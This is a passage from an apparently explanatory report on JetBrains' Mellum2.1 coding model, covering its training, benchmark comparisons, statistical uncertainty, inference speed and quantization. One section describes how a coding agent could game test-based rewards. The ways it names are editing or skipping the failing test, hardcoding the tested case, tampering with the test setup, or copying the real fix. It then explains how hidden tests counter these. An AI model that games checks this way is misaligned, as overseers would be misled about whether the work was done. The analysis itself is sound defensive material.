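These results may be better than the model would achieve on unfamiliar code, for two reasons. The researchers had analysed all 500 issues while developing their method, including the 270 they later tested on, and 180 of those 270 came from repositories that also supplied training issues. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score from 15.7% to 20.2%, and on SWE-PolyBench, which covers several languages, from 24.2% to 31.8%. These gains on unfamiliar benchmarks are good evidence that the model learned something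 general about repairing code. On DeepSWE, the model solved none of the 113 tasks before or after reinforcement learning, although it got further on some of them afterwards. This suggests that training does little for tasks that are far too hard for a small model.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that has already had a great deal of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further training raised the score of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from 68.5% to 73.0% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE and from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark. Cognition sells coding agents and published these scores to promote its model. The scores are also only weak evidence about Mellum2.1, because a model more than 200 times as large succeeds often enough to learn from tasks that a small one would always fail.

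It is less clear how few tasks are enough. Mohsin and colleagues got their gains from 230 issues, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280, rewarding it only when all the tests passed. JetBrains' thousands of environments should give a model more varied experience and less opportunity to memorize particular projects, but only JetBrains' unpublished experiments could show whether the gains are proportionally larger.

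### The cheaper alternative

Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for a small model. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with 32 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning alone. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of about 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with twice that. They estimate that their method matches the performance of SkyRL, a reinforcement learning system, at a twenty-sixth of the cost. About $2,000 was enough to beat earlier agents whose data, methods and code were all public.

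The researchers saved money mostly by not using tests, so no one had to install the project or write a test for it. First, they told a stronger "teacher" model that there was some kind of bug near a randomly chosen function and let it make a change. The teacher then described the change as a programmer would when proposing it to colleagues. In a second run, the teacher saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. If enough lines from the first version appeared in the second, the researchers kept the run as a training example.

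Many of these examples could contain faulty code. Shen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a model mainly learns from a recorded run how to read an instruction, navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. In their experiments, checking the examples more strictly made almost no difference to the finished agent.

They concede that a student trained this way can't get much better than its teacher. This is a major limit for the strongest models, which may have no way to improve except reinforcement learning. That limit doesn't help JetBrains' case, because Mellum2.1 is far from the frontier and much stronger open models were available to teach it.

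Mellum2's fine-tuning data already included recorded repository edits, and JetBrains was still unhappy with how the model worked in a repository. This is some evidence that fine-tuning alone was not enough. But the amount and quality of those recordings are unknown, and the Thinking variant learned from at most five replies in each, so better fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

Results from Mohsin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work best together. Reinforcement learning added 4.0 points when applied directly to the original model and 7.8 points when applied after fine-tuning. A model that has seen good examples succeeds more often, so more of its groups contain both passes and failures. But the fine-tuning examples came from the model being trained, not from a stronger teacher. No one has published a fair test of JetBrains' choice, which would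 give both methods the same budget and the same 12-billion-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues' cost estimate also compares the methods only up to the level SkyRL had reached. A method that costs less to reach that level can still stop improving sooner. JetBrains' approach makes most sense if it wanted to keep improving the model after training on good recordings had stopped helping, but that is a guess about its reasons.

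### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Reinforcement learning teaches the model to do whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. Training by imitation mostly avoids this risk.

Mellum2's Instruct variant, which is meant to answer without long reasoning, showed a mild case of this. During an early run, Kojic and colleagues noticed that it had started reasoning inside its answers and beginning many sentences with "wait". Nothing in the reward discouraged this, and the reasoning presumably helped with mathematics problems. They then reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm".

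The average number of these words in a mathematics answer fell from 7.3 to 0.6, while their rate per 1,000 characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21. The difference implies that the answers had shrunk to about a third of their former length. The model had therefore probably stopped reasoning aloud, as intended, rather than just learned to reason without these words.

Cheating on tests is more serious. Suppose the shop's failing test orders two books at 25 euros each and expects free delivery. An agent could change the test to expect a charge, tell the test program to skip the test, or add a special rule that makes delivery free for exactly two books at 25 euros. All three make the failure disappear without fixing the bug. If the reward depends on that test, a cheating attempt gets the same +0.8 as an honest repair, and training makes cheating more likely on other tasks too.

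Hidden tests block these tricks. After the agent finishes, a separate script applies its changes to the project and runs tests the agent has never seen, so altering or skipping the visible test doesn't help. The special rule for two books fails when a hidden test uses a different order, such as a single lamp for 50 euros.

This only works if the agent can't interfere with the scoring. If the tests run in the sandbox where the agent worked, the agent may have changed a setting or replaced a program that the tests rely on. *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, partly to stop it from succeeding by sabotaging the test setup. The agent could also copy the developers' fix if the sandbox contained a later version of the project that included it. AlternativeTo's summary of the Instruct training doesn't describe how JetBrains guarded against either problem.

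Even a perfectly protected test checks only what its author thought of. The shop might intend free delivery to depend on the price after discounts. If no hidden test includes a discount, a repair that uses the full price passes and earns the full reward. Hidden tests also don't detect code that is hard to read or that changes far more than necessary. They can also be too narrow, for example by requiring an exact error message that the issue never mentioned. A correct repair then fails, and the model learns to guess what the test's author expected.

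Rewarding a model for passing hidden tests may also do little to teach it to check its own changes, a skill that JetBrains advertises in Mellum2.1. The reward encourages checking only when it leads to a better repair. Mohsin and colleagues measured this skill separately by giving models a fixed set of correct and incorrect repairs and asking them to write tests to tell them apart. The model's tests rejected 73.0% of the incorrect repairs after supervised fine-tuning, and 87.4% after reinforcement learning that rewarded good tests. Rewarding only correct repairs produced about a third of that improvement. A model trained that way may run a test after every edit and still accept many of its own mistakes, because the test it wrote reflects the same misunderstanding that caused the bug.

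## What the benchmark comparisons show

JetBrains used six benchmarks to compare Mellum2.1 with Mellum2 and two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Only one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, involves repairing code in a repository. JetBrains reports that Mellum2.1 did better than Mellum2 "across the board" and improved most in agentic coding. The announcement presents the scores as charts. In discussing them, JetBrains calls Mellum2.1 the fastest model in the group under heavy load but doesn't claim that the model beats Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma 4 E4B on quality.

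### Five tests without a repository

LiveCodeBench asks the model to write programs that solve programming-contest problems. A program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on every test. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers can be checked exactly and guessing gains almost nothing. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them to be hard even for people who can search the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average.

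BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests tool use. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and must call the right function with the right arguments or recognize that none fits. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing at least 300 words or avoiding commas.

JetBrains lists gains in competitive programming, mathematics, tool calling and general knowledge. It doesn't separately mention instruction following, which IFEval tests, so the only claim that covers IFEval is the general one of improvement.

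The starting point for these gains appears in JetBrains' *Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Thinking*, the model card for Mellum2's reasoning version. All scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Mellum2 before reinforcement learning | Mellum2 after it | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 20.0 | 58.4 | 73.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.9 | 57.6 | 81.3 |
| BFCL v4 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 42.7 |
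| IFEval | 69.1 | 76.5 | 89.8 |

The finished Mellum2 was slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-9B on LiveCodeBench and BFCL but far behind on the other three benchmarks. It solved about 35 of the 60 AIME problems, compared with 44 for Qwen3.5-9B, and answered 114 of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 161. Mellum2.1 needed large gains on these tests to match Qwen3.5-9B.

Mellum2's lead on BFCL also depends on how JetBrains calculates the score, which is a simple average of five parts: the benchmark's first three versions, web search and memory. On version 3 alone, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B beat Mellum2 by 73.9% to 69.4%, but Mellum2 led on the five-part average by 45.6% to 42.9%. Different weights could change the order, so JetBrains' averages are hard to compare with BFCL scores from elsewhere.

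All six October benchmarks come from outside JetBrains, which makes the comparison more credible. In June the company had also used its own private test, which measured how often a model's answers beat those of an older Alibaba model. Mellum2 won 69.5% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 56.7%. On MixEval, a public benchmark in the same part of the table, Mellum2 scored 66.9% and Qwen3.5-9B 76.0%. A company can easily build a test around the qualities it trains for, even unintentionally.

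### An uneven gain from reinforcement learning

Mellum2's reinforcement learning nearly tripled its AIME score but lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 5.2 points. So if the October results showed Mellum2.1 gaining five points on LiveCodeBench, it would only have recovered what the earlier training had lost.

Some of the AIME gain may come from learning to finish reasoning and give answers in the right form, rather than from better mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, Mellum2 could solve three quarters of LiveCodeBench's contest problems but scored only 62.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems. Afterwards it scored 87.0% on GSM-Plus. A model that good at programming contests should do well at school arithmetic, so many of its earlier errors may have been unfinished or wrongly formatted answers. Reinforcement learning corrects such errors quickly because they always lose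 the reward.

The fall on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain. Code made up only 22% of the practice tasks, so the model may have become slightly worse at contest programming while improving at other things. The larger run for Mellum2.1 included new competitive programming tasks, and JetBrains reports a gain in that area.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported issues that developers of open-source Python projects later fixed. "Verified" means that software developers checked the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix. It can search, edit and run code freely, and the harness then collects its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed.

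Hidden tests, including those the project's developers wrote for their own fix, then check the patch. Some of these tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. In the online shop example, an order of exactly 50 euros would now have to qualify for free delivery, while an order of 49 euros would still have to incur a delivery charge. The score is the percentage of issues for which every required test passes.

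This is close to the reward JetBrains used to train Mellum2.1 Instruct, so the benchmark measures almost exactly what the model was trained to do and misses whatever the reward misses.

### Who leads on repository work

AlternativeTo reports in its summary of the November release that Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than Mellum2.1 Instruct on SWE-bench Verified. Mellum2.1 Instruct doubled its predecessor's score on that benchmark, matched Qwen3.5-9B on multi-step tool use, and led its peer group in code generation.

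The October model probably does slightly better than Instruct, because AlternativeTo says Instruct performs nearly as well on agentic coding while generating about half as many tokens. The October model may or may not match Qwen3.5-9B. JetBrains doesn't claim the lead in its discussion of the October results, so the safest reading is that Mellum2.1 greatly reduced a weakness without clearly overtaking its main rival.

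Reasoning seems to help much less here than in programming contests. On LiveCodeBench, Mellum2's reasoning version scored 69.9% and the version without reasoning 37.2%, according to JetBrains' *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Instruct*. A contest solution has to be right on the first attempt, so long reasoning is useful. An agent in a repository can run its code, read the error and try again, which may partly replace written reasoning.

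How much a doubled score matters depends on where it started. An agent that rose from 10% to 20% would still fail four times in five, while one that rose from 30% to 60% would be useful for many small repairs. Part of the gain may also come from operating the harness correctly. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that when the Canadian company Cohere trained its coding model North Mini Code with reinforcement learning, the model made fewer malformed tool calls and finished in fewer steps. An agent that stops wasting attempts on malformed calls will solve more issues even if it understands code no better. A developer would still benefit, provided the agent made similar calls in the developer's own harness.

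### Larger open models and the frontier

Somewhat larger open models do well on SWE-bench Verified. In Cohere's results, which Raschka reproduces, North Mini Code solved 67.6% of the issues and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 73.4%. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, so it does only slightly more computation per token than Mellum2.1 but needs about three times as much memory for its parameters. It is a strong alternative to Mellum2.1 for a company whose hardware can hold it.

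Frontier models are difficult to place on the same scale because developers now often compare strong models on other tests. Poolside left SWE-bench Verified out of its July comparison and used harder or broader benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. North Mini Code scores 40.2% on Pro and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 49.5%, each about 25 points below its Verified score. Poolside (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 63.2% on Pro.

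The gap is wider on DeepSWE, where Mohsin and colleagues' small agent solved no tasks. Poolside's July figures for version 1.1 of the benchmark put Claude Sonnet 5 at 54.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna Max at 67.0%. By October an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had reached about 74%, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). DeepSeek's model also scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

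Based on these scores, a larger agent using Mellum2.1 as a sub-agent could plausibly give it repairs that need one clear idea and a few edits. The larger agent should probably handle long changes across many files itself, as these are closer to what DeepSWE tests.

### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of this variation, is:

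$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that solves half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true score of roughly 46% to 54%. AIME has only 60 problems, so at Mellum2's score of 58.4%, the standard error is 6.4 points and the range is about 46% to 71%.

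When two models' scores are compared, the errors in both scores combine. Qwen3.5-9B led Mellum2 by 15 points on AIME, with a standard error of about 8.5. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Qwen's 23.7-point lead on GPQA is much less likely to be due to chance, with a standard error of about 4.5. Mellum2's 1.6-point lead on LiveCodeBench is effectively a tie, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points if JetBrains used all of the roughly 1,050 problems in that version. On the same assumption, the 5.2-point fall after reinforcement learning was probably real.

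The doubling on SWE-bench Verified is also unlikely to be chance. Even a rise from 5% to 10%, or 25 more solved issues, would be three times its standard error, and doubling a higher score would be stronger evidence. Smaller gains could be chance. Cohere reports that reinforcement learning added 3.0 points to North Mini Code's SWE-bench score, which is about one standard error if each version attempted the 500 issues once.

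Both models attempt the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison than these calculations, which treat the tasks as different. Suppose one model solves 40 issues that the other misses, and misses 25 that the other solves. The difference is 15 issues, or 3 points. Issues that both solve or both miss don't affect the difference, and its standard error falls from about 3 points to 1.6. Calculating this requires results for each task, which a chart of total scores doesn't include.

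Random token sampling also makes scores vary, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces that variation. Poolside averaged its July scores over three or four attempts per task, depending on the benchmark, and published the full trajectory of every attempt, so readers can check for broken sandboxes, lucky guesses and cheating. JetBrains published no comparable set of runs with its October announcement.

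### The same setup for every model

Running all four models in one setup removes a serious source of error, because the harness can change a model's score considerably. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits it uses for this benchmark. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the same models performed significantly better after the upgrade. Comparing a score from the old setup with one from the new would therefore be misleading.

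Identical conditions can still favour one model. JetBrains doesn't name the harness in its announcement. If it resembled Mellum2.1's training environments, Mellum2.1 would have been trained on similar tools and formats, while Qwen3.5-9B would not. Mellum2 would have had the same disadvantage as Qwen3.5-9B, so some of the improvement from Mellum2 to Mellum2.1 could come from training in environments similar to the harness.

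Text generation settings also affect benchmark scores. For the Mellum2 report, Kojic and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and limited reasoning to 32,000 tokens. Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it can cause a reasoning model to write the same passage over and over. Solutions left unfinished at the token limit count as wrong, which lowers scores more for models that reason at greater length, even if they would eventually have reached the right answer.

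JetBrains recommends different settings to users. The example in Mellum2's model card has the model pick tokens partly at random and allows up to 81,920 of them. Mellum2 and its rivals might therefore score higher in normal use than in JetBrains' own test. The October announcement doesn't specify whether JetBrains kept the earlier settings.

For the models it compared with its own, Poolside instead used the highest score available from the model's developer, the benchmark's creators or an independent leaderboard. This makes it harder for a company to gain an advantage by testing a rival badly, but it mixes scores from different harnesses. Ideally a company would report both its own test results for rival models and the best scores available elsewhere. If its own test of Qwen3.5-9B came out well below Alibaba's published result, readers would know to look for a problem with the setup.

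The comparison between Mellum2 and Mellum2.1 is more trustworthy than the one with Qwen3.5-9B. Raschka argues that comparing two versions of a model in the same setup reveals more about its reinforcement learning than comparing different companies' models. The Mellum comparison is slightly less clean than the one for North Mini Code, because JetBrains also changed its data and methods, while Cohere compared its model immediately before and after one stage of training. But Mellum's architecture stayed the same, so differences in size or speed can't explain the gain.

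### Contamination

The answers to SWE-bench Verified are public, because the projects' developers published their fixes. Mellum2's pre-training data included source code and commit messages from public repositories. Unless JetBrains removed the benchmark's projects, that data may include the repaired files, and the model could reproduce a fix without having to find the bug.

The problem of memorized fixes also affects rival models, since developers generally train language models on public code. Memorization is also a weak explanation for the gain from Mellum2 to Mellum2.1. JetBrains says it made its changes after pre-training, so both versions should have had the same chance to memorize fixes during pre-training.

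The new reinforcement learning tasks are a more likely source of contamination. Some came from open datasets, and even if they included none of the 500 test issues, training on other issues from the same projects would teach the model where things are in those repositories. Mohsin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that this kind of training also teaches skills that transfer to new code. JetBrains describes how it filtered its tasks but doesn't mention removing benchmark problems or projects.

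AIME and LiveCodeBench raise similar doubts. People discuss AIME solutions online soon after each exam, and both exams in JetBrains' set took place well before Mellum2.1's release in October 2026. LiveCodeBench records when each problem appeared so that evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. But the newest problems in version 6 are from April 2025, a year and a half before the release, so the dates no longer help evaluators avoid problems the model may have seen in training.

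### Python projects and other people's code

*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, by engineers at the data company Snowflake, criticizes SWE-bench more broadly. SWE-bench's tasks come from Python projects with about 3,000 source files each, and developers increasingly tune models to do well on such benchmarks. Snowflake's main repository has 63,000 source files, not counting tests, and is mostly Java and C++. The engineers conclude that a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent will perform there.

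Snowflake built a private benchmark, SnowPR, from 65 changes it had already reviewed and merged. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes written only in Java, but 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++. SWE-bench Verified can't detect this weakness. Snowflake sells a coding agent and used SnowPR to promote it, so its ranking of agents deserves some caution, but the gap between Java-only and mixed changes doesn't obviously help promote its agent.

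The criticism is especially relevant to JetBrains, whose best-known product is an editor for Java. The version of Mellum2 without reasoning scored 78.4% on EvalPlus, a set of short Python problems, and 67.1% on MultiPL-E, which covers seven languages. Because the problems and tests differ, the gap only weakly suggests that the model was worse outside Python. Mellum2.1's SWE-bench Verified score doesn't show whether JetBrains has closed that gap.

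Snowflake's own results also partly counter the criticism. Its best agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. Strong general coding ability evidently carried over to a large private codebase unlike the public benchmarks. It may carry over less well in small models, which can store less knowledge about unusual languages and build tools. SnowPR did not include a model of Mellum2.1's size.

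JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) raises a related objection to relying on a single score, pointing out that two models can solve the same number of tasks and still differ in ways that matter to a developer.

### Independent tests

No independent benchmark results for Mellum2.1 appear to have been published by early December 2026. The one outside measurement of Mellum2 differs sharply from the official one. *Mellum2-12B-SFT-DPO-Experiment* reports that Mellum2's reasoning version scored 30% on LiveCodeBench v6, while JetBrains had reported 69.9%. The score fell to 19% after further training on 3,000 programming examples, and the report suggests that the model may have overfitted this small dataset.

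The 40-point difference is far too large to be chance, but it probably doesn't mean that JetBrains' score is wrong. The outside result is even lower than the 37.2% that JetBrains reported for the version without reasoning. Possible causes include cutting off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer, a mistake in the prompt format, or a harder selection of problems. The project's developers were testing a training system, not trying to reproduce JetBrains' figure. Still, a user who applies the wrong limits to Mellum2.1 could lose as much performance as they apparently did.

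## How fast it runs and what hardware it needs

JetBrains says that on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, Mellum2.1 serves almost twice as many tokens as Qwen3.5-9B under heavy load. It also says that, on the same hardware, multi-token prediction makes Mellum2.1 about 1.6 times faster on a single request than it is without it. For the November model, Mellum2.1 Instruct, AlternativeTo reports that it generates tokens roughly 1.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-9B on a single request and up to 1.8 times as fast under load.

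JetBrains says Mellum2.1 is as fast as Mellum2 because the architecture is the same. The Mellum2 report is therefore useful for absolute speeds, although its tests used an H100, which has less memory and lower memory bandwidth than an H200.

### One request and a busy server

Kojic and colleagues ran Mellum2 on one H100 with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and reduced the parameters to 8 bits each. Every request had about 2,304 tokens of input and 256 of output, the averages for code completion in JetBrains' editors. With one request at a time, Mellum2 generated 192 tokens per second and Qwen2.5-7B 193. In a second test, the researchers sent requests back-to-back to keep the server full, and Mellum2 generated 5,179 tokens per second across all requests, 21% more than Qwen2.5-7B and 79% more than Qwen3-8B.

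These leads are smaller than the one JetBrains advertised in June, when it said Mellum2 was more than twice as fast as similar-sized models. The size of the lead depends heavily on the model used for comparison. Qwen3-8B is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, but it completed 11.3 requests per second, while Qwen2.5-7B completed 16.7. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with eight key-value sets each, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with four each, so Qwen3-8B's KV cache takes up about two and a half times as much memory per token.

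The total throughput under load also doesn't measure how fast a single reply arrives. If the server were handling 100 requests at once, each would get about 52 tokens per second, and a 256-token reply would take about 5 seconds instead of 1.3.

### Where the time goes

For a single request, speed is usually limited by how fast the GPU can read the active parameters from memory. At 8 bits, Mellum2's 2.4 billion active parameters take up 2.4 GB. The fastest H100 can read that in about 0.7 milliseconds, while reading Qwen2.5-7B's parameters takes about 2 milliseconds.

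But at 192 tokens per second, each token took 5.2 milliseconds, and reading parameters can account for only a small part of that. Mellum2 was no faster than Qwen2.5-7B, even though it read far fewer parameters. Much of the remaining time is probably spent running the layers one after another. Both models have 28 layers, and each layer starts several small jobs on the GPU.

A busy server processes tokens from many requests in one pass, so they can share the cost of reading the parameters. In a mixture of experts, however, different tokens need different experts. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cites a formula for how many distinct experts *n* tokens will use in a layer, assuming that the router chooses evenly and independently. With *N* experts and *m* active for each token, the expected number is:

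$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{m}{N}\right)^n\right)$$

Mellum2 activates eight of its 64 experts for each token, so generating one token uses 8 experts, while a batch of two uses about 15, a batch of eight about 42, and a batch of 32 about 63. With 32 requests, the GPU reads nearly the whole model, about five times as much as for one request, but it produces 32 tokens instead of one. Computation then limits speed more, which gives Mellum2 an advantage because each token still uses only 2.4 billion parameters.

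If computation were the only limit, Mellum2 would be about three times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B. It is only 21% faster, which suggests that other factors slow it considerably, such as reading the KV caches and running many small experts, which GPUs do less efficiently than one large calculation.

Speed also depends on the workload. At 20.2 requests per second, the server took in about 46,500 input tokens per second, nine times its output. That averages about 2,300 input tokens per request. A coding agent may send a session history of 50,000 tokens in one request, most of it already cached from the previous step. The Mellum2 tests don't cover that case.

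### Drafting a token and checking it

In speculative decoding, a fast component drafts tokens and the main model checks them (vLLM, 2026). Mellum2.1 uses its extra prediction layer to draft, which yields two tokens from one pass through the main model.

Suppose the model is repairing the online shop's delivery rule and has just chosen the token for "greater than or equal to". The extra layer takes that token and the vector the main model has just computed, and drafts the next token, "50". The main model then processes both tokens in a single pass. Its output for the first token gives its own choice of next token. If that is also "50", the software keeps the draft, and the output for "50" gives the token after it, so the pass produces two tokens. If the main model chooses a variable name instead, the software uses that name and discards the draft, so the pass produces one token, as usual.

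When the software picks tokens partly at random, the standard rule is to divide the main model's probability for the drafted token by the draft layer's and accept the token with that probability, up to a maximum of 1. If the main model gives "50" a probability of 0.6 and the draft layer gives it 0.8, the software accepts it 75% of the time. After a rejection, it draws from the main model's probabilities, corrected for the drafts it has already accepted. The output follows the same probabilities as ordinary generation, so the extra speed shouldn't lower the model's benchmark scores.

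Let *p* be the share of drafts accepted and *c* the extra time for drafting and checking, as a fraction of an ordinary pass. Each round produces 1 + *p* tokens on average and takes 1 + *c* times as long, so:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1 + p}{1 + c}$$

For a speedup of 1.6, *p* has to be 60% if the extra work takes no time, 76% if it adds 10%, and 92% if it adds 20%. If it adds more than 25%, one draft per pass can't give a speedup of 1.6.

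JetBrains' figure is plausible given another model's results. protoLabsAI's *Ornith 1.0 9B MTP GGUF* reports that a 9-billion-parameter model accepted about 77% of its drafts and generated text 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. If that model drafts one token at a time, drafting made each generation step take 4% to 26% longer. AlternativeTo's figure for the Mellum2.1 models, "up to 1.8 times", would require them to accept at least 80% of their drafts when drafting one token at a time. That figure may come from very predictable text, or from running the extra layer repeatedly to draft several tokens, which vLLM allows.

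### Why the gain varies

Two tokens together use about 15 experts per layer, instead of 8 for one, so by the formula above, checking a draft makes the GPU read about 50% more parameters. If reading parameters took all the time, even drafts that were always right could make Mellum2.1 at most 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, times as fast.

JetBrains measured more than that, probably because a single request on a large GPU spends much of its time on other work, which a pass over two tokens does only once. Neighbouring tokens also tend to share experts. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten mixture-of-experts models with between 30 billion and a trillion parameters. They found this overlap, and they also found that in recent models with many small experts, the expert layers accounted for a much smaller share of the running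 time than of the parameters. These models sped up more with few requests than at moderate load, where earlier work had predicted the largest speedups.

How much drafting helps also depends on the kind of text. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested Mixtral, an older model with eight large experts per layer. Drafting three tokens at a time made it 39% faster on code and 54% slower on mathematics. Mellum2.1 drafts with a built-in layer and has much smaller experts, so it may never slow down that much. But it writes long reasoning as well as code, and the results for the two could differ widely while averaging 1.6.

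JetBrains claims the 1.6-fold speedup only for a single request. Under heavy load the gain should shrink, because a rejected draft token uses computation that could have served another request. In the extreme case, checking two tokens takes twice as long as processing one. At 76% acceptance, each step would then produce an average of 1.76 tokens in twice the time, so the model would run at 0.88 times its normal speed.

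Mellum2 users couldn't use multi-token prediction at first because the files released in June lacked the extra layer. JetBrains said on Hugging Face that the layer would probably need repair after reinforcement learning, presumably because that training had changed the main model, whose output the layer has to predict. IT之家's *JetBrains 编程 AI 模型 Mellum2.1 发布* reported that multi-token prediction for vLLM was still to come when Mellum2.1 was released in October. AlternativeTo reports that both Mellum2.1 models had the layer by late November.

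### Tokens per second and time per task

How long a model takes to finish a task depends on both how fast it generates tokens and how many it writes. Mellum2.1 Instruct uses about half as many tokens as the reasoning model on agentic coding, so at the same speed it spends about half as long generating.

Suppose the reasoning model writes 12,000 tokens to repair a bug and Instruct writes 6,000. Both generate 200 tokens per second, or 320 with multi-token prediction. Running the tests and other commands takes 40 seconds in every case. These numbers are invented, apart from the ratios of 2 and 1.6:

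| Model | Generating (seconds) | Running commands (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning model with multi-token prediction | 38 | 40 | 78 |
| Instruct | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Instruct with multi-token prediction | 19 | 40 | 59 |

Halving the number of tokens saves more time than generating them 1.6 times as fast. Doing both cuts the total time by only 41%, because the tests take as long as before. If Instruct is 1.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-9B would still spend less time generating whenever it needed under 71% as many tokens.

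### Fitting the model into memory

All 12.15 billion parameters have to fit in memory. At 16 bits each, they take up 24.3 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB graphics card can hold. At 8 bits they need about 12.2 GB, and at 4 bits about 6.1 GB. vLLM's instructions for running the June model, *JetBrains/Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Thinking*, list about 29 GB as the requirement at 16 bits. The difference of nearly 5 GB probably covers working memory and the KV cache, which needs about 1.9 GB at full context.

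Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, makes the model practical on most personal computers. The usual file format is GGUF, which llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio can run. Files are somewhat larger than the number of parameters times the nominal bits per parameter, because each small group of parameters also needs a scaling factor and some parts of the model keep more bits. A common 4-bit version of Mellum2, Q4_K_M, is 8.07 GB. It should fit in memory on a 16 GB laptop, with some room for the cache and other programs.

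JetBrains published GGUF files for Mellum2 within days of the June release. The download counts in JetBrains' *Mellum2 GGUF* total about 32,000 for the Instruct version and 5,000 for the reasoning version. This is consistent with local users' later requests for a more concise model. For Mellum2.1, JetBrains promised GGUF files in October, and both models had them by late November.

An 8 GB machine is too small for Mellum2, even at 4 bits. In *Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct Q4_K_M on Jetson Orin Nano 8GB*, a user reports trying the 4-bit version on a small Nvidia board whose CPU and GPU share 8 GB of memory. The model failed to load on the GPU and was impractically slow on the CPU. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B uses roughly three times as many parameters per token, but its 4.68 GB file fits in memory, and it ran on the same board at about 11 tokens per second.

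### What quantization costs

The published evidence on quantization comes from users' tests of Mellum2. CodeFault, in *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Thinking GGUF*, measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. CodeFault ran the same test for *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Instruct GGUF*:

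| Format | File size (GB) | Perplexity, reasoning version | Perplexity, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 24.3 | 9.40 | 14.79 |
| Q8_0 | 12.9 | 9.37 | 13.22 |
| Q6_K | 10.9 | 9.73 | 17.79 |
| Q5_K_M | 9.21 | 9.45 | 14.60 |
| Q4_K_M | 8.07 | 9.74 | 14.09 |
| Q4_0 | 6.91 | 18.67 | 180.48 |

Q4_0, a simpler 4-bit format, clearly damages both versions. The other rows are harder to interpret. For Instruct, Q4_K_M scores better than both Q6_K and the 16-bit original, even though it uses fewer bits than either. Perplexity also didn't predict visible problems. At Q4_0, the reasoning version repeated tokens endlessly, but Instruct did not, even though Instruct's perplexity had risen twelvefold. CodeFault used 512-token pieces of Wikipedia text, which is very different from editing code over dozens of steps.

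An agent has to copy file names and lines of code exactly into its tool calls. In *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Instruct mlx 4bit*, jedisct1 argues that storing attention and the output table at 4 bits makes a coding model produce malformed calls. jedisct1's version, made for Apple computers, keeps those parts and the routers at 8 bits and stores only the experts at 4. The experts hold more than 90% of the parameters, so the average rises only to about 4.85 bits per parameter. In repeated multi-step coding tasks, jedisct1 found no malformed calls and saw the same behaviour as in the full-precision model.

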